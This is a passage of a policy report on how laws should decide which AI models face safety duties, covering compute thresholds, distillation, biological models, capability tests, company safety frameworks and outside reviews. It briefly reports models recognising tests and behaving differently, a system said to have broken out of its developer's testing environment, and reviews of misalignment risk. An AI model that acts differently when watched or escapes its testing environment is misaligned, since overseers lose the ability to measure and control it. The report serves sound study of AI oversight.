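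Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that, in OpenAI's loss data, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress across the industry sped up on three of four capability measures, and attributes the speedup to reasoning models.

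Companies would train models this way even without any law, because it works, but a badly drafted compute count could push them further. According to Lorica, Anthropic has warned that a limit on pre-training would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning. This is a strong argument against Heim and Koessler's 2024 proposal to count only pre-training compute. The EU and California also count later training, which removes the simplest way to stay under the threshold.

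The broader count cannot adjust for the greater effect of each operation used in reasoning training. A statute could multiply those operations by some factor before adding them to the total, but nobody knows what the factor should be, and it probably varies with the quality of the base model. The mismatch may shrink without any such adjustment. Epoch reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. That growth has to slow once reasoning training takes up most of a developer's chips, and by then a simple count would include a lot of it. For now, a lower threshold with a simple count is more defensible than invented weights.

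The compute count also needs a clear list of what it includes. Epoch found that existing rules left out the work of building reward models, which are separate models that grade the answers of the model being trained. This work can involve generating and judging millions of responses. A drafter can fix the omission by naming reward models in the definition.

Some researchers would replace compute with loss, which Pachocki proposes as a shared measure for safety standards. Its advantage is that a more efficient algorithm shows up in the loss straight away. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, capability scores still rose about half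 as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Loss also varies with the data and with how a developer splits text into tokens, which makes it hard to compare companies. Loss would be useful to collect, but it is not ready to serve as a legal trigger.

### More compute after training

A trained model can do better with more compute, which lets it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds no mention of this inference compute in the EU AI Act, the revoked American executive order or the emerging British approach. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 when it can sample repeatedly and reason for longer. This hundredfold reduction is hypothetical, and the real one will vary by task.

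Developers offer longer reasoning because customers pay for it. Using it to stay below a training-compute threshold would be expensive for a mass-market product. DeepSeek-V3 performs about 74 billion operations per token, two for each active parameter, so an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes at least 7.4 × 10^15 FLOP. At 10 million such answers a day, DeepSeek would use as much compute in about 45 days as it used to train the model.

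An attacker who made a thousand attempts of that length would use 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a 400,000th of the training total. Someone who needs one working exploit can put far more compute into each answer than the developer would give an ordinary customer. This matters most for open-weight models, because their developers can't control how long other people run them.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a drafting change that would measure a model by a weighted sum of the logarithms of its training and inference compute. With both weights set to 1 as an illustration, a model trained on 10^24 FLOP that uses 10^15 for an answer scores 24 + 15 = 39, the same as a model trained on 10^25 that uses 10^14. The formula captures the trade-off between training and inference compute, but it would be a poor trigger for safety duties. Users decide how much inference compute to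 apply, often long after release, so the developer cannot calculate the score before training. Any new setting or cheaper chip could also move the model into another tier.

Tools raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model a much stronger programmer, with no further training, by connecting it to files, programs and other software. A definition based on compute cannot sensibly cover this, so the rule has to require testers to give the model the tools and running time that a determined user would have.

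### Distillation

A distilled "student" model can be much more capable than one would expect from its own training compute, because it learns much of what its larger "teacher" can do. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. DistilBERT was a small language model from before the chatbot era, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for frontier systems, but distillation is now common among them. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models with help from a larger one called Behemoth.

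Developers usually distill models to reduce the cost of serving customers, since a small model is quicker and cheaper to run. Distillation also suits developers with modest budgets. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that for models of up to 14 billion parameters, reinforcement learning typically does worse than distillation and costs substantially more. A company could also use distillation to stay below a compute threshold, and outsiders couldn't tell which motive it had. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check whether a developer used distillation to get below a threshold.

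Closing the distillation gap by adding the teacher's training compute to the student's would cover far too many models. A tiny model that sorts customer emails would have a total above 10^26 if it had learned from a frontier model, although it could hurt nobody. A better clause would make distillation from a top-tier model a reason to examine the student, and would apply the full duties only if the student kept a substantial part of the teacher's dangerous abilities.

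Such a clause works best when one company trains both models, because that company has the teacher's records and is probably already in the tier. An outside developer may have collected the teacher's answers through a paid service without knowing how much compute was used to train it. A rule can require that developer to disclose which model it copied, but regulators cannot expect it to report the teacher's compute accurately.

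### Reusing existing models

Developers can also start from a model that someone else has trained. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists three ways to reach frontier abilities while staying below a training compute threshold: fine-tuning an existing model, reusing its components, or expanding it by adding parameters and training it further. These methods save money, which is why thousands of developers build on open-weight models, but they would also help a company that wanted to report less training compute.

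If the total excludes compute that a new developer inherits, the last company to modify a model can report only its own contribution. But if inherited compute counts, anyone who makes a trivial change to a very large model crosses the threshold. The EU's one-third rule is a compromise between these results, but several companies may each make a modest change that never reaches a third of the original compute. A drafter can reduce that problem by adding up the compute used for all changes since the last version that a responsible developer tested.

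Ball describes a method from the Japanese company Sakana AI that merges open models using very little new compute. The merged model scored better than any of its component models. The European guidelines already count the compute used to train each component, so merging two models trained on 6 × 10^24 FLOP each produces one with a total of 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold. This stops a company from using merging to stay below the threshold, but it can also cover a model that is hardly better than its components, whose provider would then have to rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

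### Biological models

A model trained on DNA, RNA or protein sequences can be dangerous with very little compute, because it has only one subject to learn. For example, a hypothetical model with 7 billion parameters might train on 2 trillion letters of DNA, with each letter as one token. The parameter formula gives 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the EU threshold and less than a thousandth of the American one. The developer would not have to economize on compute or evade the rules to stay below both thresholds, because the subject does not need a larger run.

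Lowering the general compute threshold would not solve the problem. A threshold low enough to cover this model would also cover hundreds of ordinary chatbots. In most cases the model would still fall outside the law, because the EU and American statutes regulate general-purpose models and this one works only with genetic sequences.

President Biden's executive order addressed the problem by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The approach is sound, although the invented model would fall just below even that threshold. A developer could also avoid it by mixing in enough ordinary text to bring the biological share below half, so that the model no longer counted as trained "mainly" on biological data. Counting the compute spent on biological data, whatever its share of the total, would prevent this.

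A compute threshold for biological models would cover a different group of developers. At the prices given earlier, 10^23 FLOP costs roughly $70,000 to $130,000, which a university laboratory could pay. Duties designed for the largest AI companies would be badly out of proportion for such a laboratory. A notice to the regulator and a check of the training data would make more sense as a first step, particularly since the risk depends heavily on which organisms the sequences come from. A model trained only on sequences from crop plants may have used as much compute as one trained on sequences from dangerous human viruses.

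### Do new dangers still appear first in the largest models?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls compute thresholds "shortsighted" and likely to fail. Hooker mainly objects that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will emerge at a given scale. Hooker also noted that no deployed model then met the American threshold. Several models have since passed it, but the relationship between compute and risk is still uncertain.

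Ball contrasts compute thresholds with American banking law, which regulates banks more heavily as they grow. Banks generally want to grow anyway, but compute is a cost that every developer already wants to cut, so a legal threshold weakens itself by giving developers another reason to use less. Ball also argues that if officials raise the threshold to keep up with the frontier, smaller companies will soon have the same abilities below it, and if they leave it where it is, much of the industry will end up under supervision. He would use compute for reporting at most, and put the effort into technical standards and existing law.

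Epoch AI identifies three problems with compute thresholds: some compute adds more ability than other compute, rules leave out some of the compute that matters, and tools and running time add ability after training. It argues that raising or lowering the threshold will probably not be enough, because the training process is changing. But it also acknowledges that frontier capabilities will probably still arise where developers spend the most compute.

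Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) argues that a compute threshold only has to identify which models to test for dangers that do not exist yet. New abilities are likely to appear first in the models with the most compute. If a regulator tests those models and finds nothing, it can raise the threshold and test the next generation. The alternative is to test every new model for dangerous capabilities, which the largest companies could afford but many start-ups could not.

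Some technical evidence supports the idea that the largest developers reach new abilities first. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs grow. Davidson (2026) illustrates the effect with made-up numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, where a technique might save a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If many advances behave this way, small developers cannot catch up simply by copying the frontier's methods. DeepSeek-V3 is also consistent with the largest developers being first, since it came close to abilities that companies with bigger budgets had already shown.

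Compute is a better guide to which developers pose risks than to which models do. OpenAI's reasoning models overtook models with as much or more pre-training, so the newest abilities did not always appear in the company's largest training run, though they did appear at one of the companies with the most compute. A regulator that tested only the largest model from each developer could have missed the one with the newest abilities.

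With that correction, the defenders' reply deals fairly well with better algorithms and reinforcement learning. Both make a given amount of compute more powerful, but the leading companies, which have the methods and the chips, usually benefit first. The reply also greatly weakens Hooker's point about prediction, because a screening test does not need to forecast which ability will emerge at which scale. It covers distillation in part, since a student model is normally trained after its teacher. Training hidden across many small sites is another concern, although Transformer thinks it very unlikely that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and lie to the government about it.

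Ball's remark that the largest companies already test their models carefully is a weaker objection now than it was in 2024. A company can drop a voluntary test when a competitor gets ahead, and the system Representative Houchin described in July 2026 had broken out of its developer's testing environment.

The reply does not cover narrow biological models, which need not be near the frontier, or abilities that users bring out of a smaller model with tools or long running times. Transformer suggests that a law could also count inference compute, or cover any model as capable as those at the compute line, though it calls the second option "a bit of a fudge". That option would also require someone to measure capability, which the compute line was supposed to postpone.

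The largest gap is what happens after a danger has appeared. Transformer explicitly leaves aside whether thresholds should eventually fall as dangerous abilities spread to smaller models. Suppose the largest training run today uses 10^26 FLOP and the line is at 10^25. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the largest runs at about fivefold a year, so in two years the largest would use 2.5 × 10^27. A developer just below the line would then be using about 250 times less compute than the largest run, up from 10 times less today. But if efficiency improves threefold a year, that developer could build roughly what 9 × 10^25 FLOP would have built at the start, nearly the old frontier. If tests had found that the old frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon, raising the line to keep pace with the largest runs would exempt equivalent models from supervision just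 as many more companies became able to train them.

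## Testing for dangerous capabilities

A threshold based on what a model can do, unlike one based on training compute, need not go out of date as training gets cheaper. A model that can coach a science graduate through making a pathogen is equally dangerous whether its developer used 10^24 operations or 10^27, and whether the developer trained it from scratch, distilled it from a larger model or merged it from open parts. Researchers call tests of what a model can do capability evaluations. The difficulty is that someone has to decide what to test, how hard to try and which results count as dangerous, and at present that is usually the company that wants to release the model.

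### From a harm to a test

Companies that test for dangerous capabilities follow much the same procedure. For biological weapons it goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a harm, such as an attack with a known pathogen that kills a large number of people.
2. Trace how it could come about. A small group has to obtain the pathogen, produce enough of it and release it before anyone stops them.
3. Name the ability that would make the harm likelier. If most such groups fail for lack of expertise, the ability to look for is expert coaching.
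4. Fix a level, for example enough help to make a real difference to someone with an undergraduate science degree.
5. Test the model with its safeguards switched off, because a thief who copies it will face none.
6. Apply the safeguards that match the result.

Under the version of its safety policy used in 2025, Anthropic had to strengthen its protections when a model crossed a capability threshold. A matching list of required safeguards set the standard those protections had to meet.

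Every step after the second depends on whether the scenario described there is right. If would-be attackers mostly lack materials, a model that can answer every virology question adds little danger, but a written virology exam would still flag it as dangerous. The exam is also the wrong test if attackers lack practical laboratory skill, because it measures only written knowledge.

### Levels of risk and levels of ability

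A capability threshold describes what a model can do, without specifying how likely anyone is to do harm with it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts this with a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

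A hypothetical example shows how a limit on risk could be converted into a limit on capability. Suppose 20 groups a year would attempt a biological attack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly chance of a successful attack is then about 1 in 500. If a legislature decides that a model may add no more than 1 in 1,000 to that figure, a model without safeguards may raise each group's chance to 1.5 in 10,000. If safeguards keep nine in ten groups from using the model, it could raise the remaining groups' chances sixfold, to 6 in 10,000, before exceeding the limit.

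The answer depends heavily on the guesses behind it. With 200 groups instead of 20, the unguarded model could raise each group's chance by only 5%. Nobody knows the number of groups to within a factor of ten, which is why Koessler and colleagues don't want companies to base decisions on risk estimates alone. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the latter. They also warn that a numerical limit on risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

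This scheme helps a drafter by separating a political question from a technical one. The political question is how much added danger the public should accept, and Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to answer it. The technical question is which ability would add that much danger. In 2024 they found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Anthropic now grades risks in words in its reports, so an outsider cannot tell whether "low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. In its August 2026 report, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

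### One threshold in three company frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written safety framework with a threshold for models that could help relative amateurs make a biological weapon. Anthropic's framework is the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. OpenAI's is the *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law, but kept the older framework as the foundation. Google DeepMind's is the *Frontier Safety Framework*; this report uses the September 2025 version.

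| Framework and level | Who gets the help | What crossing leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Filters on requests and answers, exemptions only for trusted users, a continuing search for ways round the filters, security against theft |
| OpenAI, "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | No release until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk |
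| Google DeepMind, first level of "uplift" (added ability) | Actors with low to medium resources | No general release until an internal body accepts the case that the model is safe |

The levels sound alike, but testers are left to judge how much help counts as "significant", Anthropic's word, or "meaningful", OpenAI's. OpenAI at least sets a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. That matters because a company that compares each model with the previous year's will find a small difference every time. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar complaint about the safeguards against misuse, finding it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

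The companies also focus on larger disasters than legislators do. OpenAI's framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas the federal bill starts at 50 casualties or $1 billion. Anthropic notes that its use of "catastrophic risk" doesn't follow any statutory definition. A legislature that copied the companies' thresholds into law would therefore leave out some of the harms included in its own definition.

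Anthropic and OpenAI also set a higher threshold for biological weapons, while Google DeepMind's framework stops at its first level. Anthropic calls its lower threshold CB-1 and its higher one CB-2. CB-2 concerns novel weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if it can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to such weapons. The test case is a team that has millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes but, without the model, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

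For a model above CB-2, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers could not steal or misuse it, which would probably require security at level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND. Anthropic itself commits to extending its existing protections to more kinds of request and advising policymakers on detecting the threat, but it does not promise to meet the recommendation alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the same split between what the company will do regardless of competitors and what it recommends for everyone. Anthropic argues that a company that stopped alone might let less careful rivals take the lead. That is a fair argument for a statute, which would bind the rivals too, and a reason not to assume that a company will apply its strongest safeguards just because a test shows they are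 needed.

### How well the tests follow real danger

Question sets are the cheapest tests but the least like an actual attack, and trials with people come closer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial that Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Participants using Opus 4 averaged about 63%, and the control group averaged about 25%. The institute found no comparable trial at the six other developers it examined, which included OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

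Turning a plan into a working weapon also takes laboratory work, which Hong and colleagues tested in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together modelled producing a virus from genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either AI models or only the internet.

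AI help made no significant difference to whether people finished the core set of tasks. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but even this just missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

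These results are good evidence that a 2025 chatbot could not turn most beginners into competent virologists. They are much weaker evidence on whether a model crosses a threshold worded as "significant help". Because so few people finished, a trial of this size had about a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 22%, and would more likely than not have missed a doubling. The pooled range includes both no effect and the 1.5-fold increase that used up the whole allowance in the invented example above. The trial also did not examine trained scientists, the group CB-2 concerns. Its results appeared six months after the laboratory work ended, by which time developers had released newer models.

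Together with the planning trial, this trial suggests that written test scores overstate what novices can do in the lab. The two trials used different people, tasks and measures, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A regulator who relied on written tests would probably impose duties somewhat early, which is less harmful than imposing them late if the duties are moderate.

#### Anthropic's judgements in 2026

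Companies can't run a trial like Hong's for every release, so they combine quicker tests with expert opinion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic based this largely on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from it across the tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had led Anthropic to place Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

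Comparing a model with its predecessor works if the predecessor was clearly below the threshold, but the judgement on Claude Mythos 5 was already close. In June, Anthropic placed it below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reached the same conclusion with some uncertainty. A series of modest improvements to a borderline model can produce one well past the threshold without any single report recording that it was crossed, so testers need to compare each model with a fixed standard as well as with its predecessor.

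Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, and Anthropic again judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision points to one reason for doubt. Anthropic relied heavily on labour-intensive evaluations, and the newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May.

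Anthropic has partly hedged against being wrong. It gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to similar models, which are similar to those its policy requires above CB-2. It also releases its most capable model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

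Finding that a model needs safeguards is of little use if nobody checks that they work, because safeguards can block legitimate requests or fail to stop misuse. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the filter was stopping too much legitimate work. The company kept the blocks on sensitive areas such as virology. That same month, its risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse. The company had not spotted the gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is.

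### How a developer can steer the result

A company often writes the threshold, picks the tests, decides how much effort to put into them and interprets the scores. Each choice requires honest judgement, which can become biased towards release even if the company falsifies nothing.

#### Rewriting the threshold

Companies revise their frameworks often, sometimes shortly before releasing a model that the revision affects. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for models above its lower weapons threshold, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. In its 2025 rewrite, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks, saying that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found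 that argument unconvincing.

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic reworded CB-2, the change most relevant to biology. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change, the earlier wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new wording requires that the model be able to replace world-leading specialists. Two weeks later, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 below the new threshold but concluded that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That conclusion is much easier to reconcile with the below-threshold judgement under the new wording than under the old.

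Anthropic called the change a clarification, with some justification. Testers can compare a model's work with a specialist's, but "help" in the old wording could mean almost anything. Thresholds written years before the models they describe are also bound to need revision. In 2024, for instance, the company found that the level it had first chosen for a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help did not justify the stricter safeguards attached to it. But when a company rewrites a threshold while a model is in testing, outsiders can't tell whether it is fixing a flaw or excusing the model from safeguards. A law could require the developer to judge any model already in training under both wordings and publish both results.

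#### Stopping too soon

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out everything a model can do. They may give it tools, let it reason at length, train it briefly on the task or let it try many times. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, a tester who gives it one attempt will probably record a failure. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. An attacker who can recognise a good answer can make all 20 attempts and use any that succeed.

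In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues measured how much such methods improve a model. They expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have produced it. Most of the methods they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold. The methods helped on different tasks, so the gains do not simply multiply, but testing a model without one good method can still make it look a generation weaker than it is.

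Anthropic (2026) reports that, in the first year of its policy, one round of tests finished three days late and some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several attempts. The policy also called for a sixfold safety buffer between a tested model and a dangerous one, but the tests in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024, it replaced the buffer and a rule about spending 1% of compute on elicitation with general requirements to match the effort of likely attackers and estimate future progress informally. It also doubled the time allowed between full rounds of testing, from three months to six.

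Outsiders know about the lapses and the changes because Anthropic published both, which is to its credit. A company that disclosed less would look better, so a law should not count the absence of reported problems in a developer's favour.

#### Models that recognise tests

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then act differently from how they do in ordinary use. A poor score can therefore mean either that a model lacks an ability or that it did not use it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes. The problem is worst for tests of how a model chooses to behave, but it also weakens a finding that a model cannot do something.

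### What outside reviewers could confirm

In October 2026, METR published an outside review of Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because they judged that the models were not yet capable enough to do that kind of damage. They placed much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on its training of the models to behave well.

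They could not confirm that the models were free of misalignment. They considered Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if one existed. Material withheld from the public version also led them to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

If a model is safe because it is weak, someone has to redo the assessment for every stronger model, and at some point the argument will no longer hold. A regulator who recorded only that METR agreed the risk was low would miss why it agreed, which is the part of the review that matters most for the next release.

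The review was also light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted the text or vetoed publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

METR had more access for a later review of whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's own research. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models in use on 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Under Anthropic's definition of that threshold, revised on 8 July, a dramatic boost from AI does not count as a crossing if other factors slow progress enough to keep the overall pace steady.

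Readers could not check the evidence, even though METR had more access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the material METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

### Making the tests harder to steer

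Outside testers are the obvious remedy because they are independent, but they don't automatically have enough time or good enough tests. METR's pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks over ten business days. METR was unpaid, Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR was not trying to verify whether the model had crossed any of the company's thresholds (METR, 2026). When METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Mythos 5, it could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do, which would have required harder tasks (METR, 2026).

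A statute can at least give testers time and independence. It can require developers to provide a version of the model without safeguards for a fixed minimum period, pay testers from a source the developer does not control and bar the developer from vetoing their conclusions. Licensing independent verifiers, as some bills propose, is one way to organise this. Voluntary arrangements leave a gap when a developer misjudges its own model. Anthropic's policy guarantees a full external review only if the company concludes that a model has crossed its automated research threshold and if the public risk report omits important information. A trust that helps govern the company can also request one. If the company wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, the policy does not guarantee the review that might have corrected the mistake.

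Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditing should come first. For loss of control in particular, there is no settled way to measure risk, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could prove or disprove. Cotra wants companies to publish much more of the evidence so that researchers can work out what a good standard would be. This objection is strong for misalignment but weaker for biology, where testers at least know which tasks they want to measure. It is a reason to publish test methods rather than to delay outside testing.

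Publishing an elicitation standard would make it harder for a developer to hide that it stopped testing early. A fixed spending rule like Anthropic's old 1% can become outdated, and a list of required techniques will miss those developed next year. A more durable rule would require the developer to report results at several levels of effort. If the score is still climbing at the highest level tested, the developer has not found the limit of the model's ability and should not claim that it has. The rule could also require the developer to try as hard as a serious attacker would.

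Some of that attacker's methods will not exist until after the test, which is the reason for a safety margin. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms, to grow fourfold between full assessments. If a newly discovered technique could then add as much as another fivefold increase, the margin would have to cover:

4 × 5 = 20-fold

The sixfold compute buffer that Anthropic had just given up would have been far too small under these assumptions. But Anthropic had dropped it because nobody could say with confidence how a difference in compute relates to a difference in dangerous ability, and that is still a good objection. A margin built into the tests is easier to defend. Google DeepMind's framework does this with early warning tests that should flag a model before it reaches the dangerous level. For biology, a strong result in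 a planning trial could trigger a laboratory trial and temporary safeguards while it runs.

#### When the result is unclear

Often nobody knows whether a model is above the line. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its lower weapons threshold, so it released the model under the stricter safeguards (*System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, 2025). OpenAI later said that it "cannot rule out" that a model had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework, for hacking.

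Writing this practice into law would give developers a reason to test well, because an unclear result would put a model inside the tier, whereas under the opposite rule they would benefit from weak testing. The stricter rule also makes sense because missing a dangerous model could cost far more than applying the duties to a safe one. In the earlier example of a $100 billion catastrophe, the duties were worthwhile once the yearly chance exceeded 1 in 10,000. A trial with 153 people that would probably miss a doubling in success cannot show that the chance is below that threshold.

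The argument against applying duties when test results are inconclusive is that clear results may become rare. Anthropic stated in February 2026 that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. If tests are inconclusive for every strong model, they no longer distinguish between those models, and every duty applies to all of them. Researchers in medicine and virology would lose the most, because the filters that block attackers also block many of the researchers' requests.

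Anthropic's response to that difficulty is a good model for people drafting a law. It maintained that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it committed to publish a report on the danger of sabotage for all future frontier models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. This was a fairly light duty, and Anthropic accepted it without waiting for proof. A law could likewise require reporting, security and outside testing whenever a result fails to rule out danger, and reserve orders to withhold a model for cases with positive evidence of danger.

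### Results come late

All of these tests require an existing model. Developers can test partly trained versions, but those may lack abilities that appear later in the run or during the reinforcement learning that follows it. By the time a reliable result arrives, the finished parameters are on the developer's servers, where someone could steal them, and the developer's staff may already be using the model. The developer has also spent the money for training, which makes a bad result harder to accept.

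OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the High level, so a test at the end of training can come in time. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. A developer that learns only from the final test that a model is Critical has already done much of the development without those safeguards.

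Small developers cannot afford to test every model, so who must test, and whose servers need guarding in the meantime, has to be decided by something known before training starts. Planned compute can serve as the criterion, and perhaps a developer's available funds can too.

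## Using the developer's revenue and spending

A developer knows its revenue and budget before it builds a model, so a threshold based on money can settle early which developers must test their models and guard their servers. Lawmakers add such thresholds to compute thresholds partly because some duties require an organisation that is able to carry them out. An outside audit, for instance, requires staff to keep records, answer the auditor's questions and fix the problems the auditor finds. If the duties cost $5 million a year, as in the earlier hypothetical example, they would take 25% of revenue at a company with revenue of $20 million and 1% at a company with $500 million.

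A company test also keeps the regulator's list short as training gets cheaper. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, cites projections that more than 200 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030. Some of those models will come from companies that are well behind the frontier by then.

### The case for regulating the company

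*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) goes further and argues that frontier safety laws should mainly target large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Dean Ball is the policy writer whose criticism of compute thresholds appears above, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a law professor.

Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly argue that some serious failures have little to do with the properties of any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a new training method, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to catch such problems. Two models may also be more dangerous together than apart. They imagine a developer with a very capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Testing each model separately could miss what the agent might do with the other model's knowledge.

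They compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. What a drug's maker does after the drug leaves the factory seldom makes it riskier, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A failure in a bank's own processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, and American law sets many banks' duties by their size. A widely used AI system is like the bank's product because its developer keeps running it, changing it and defending it against new attacks.

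Basing the duties on the company rather than on tests of its models also means that developers can't avoid them by testing weakly, and nobody has to decide when an altered model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer a sample clause that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier and expect that list to change more slowly than the models do.

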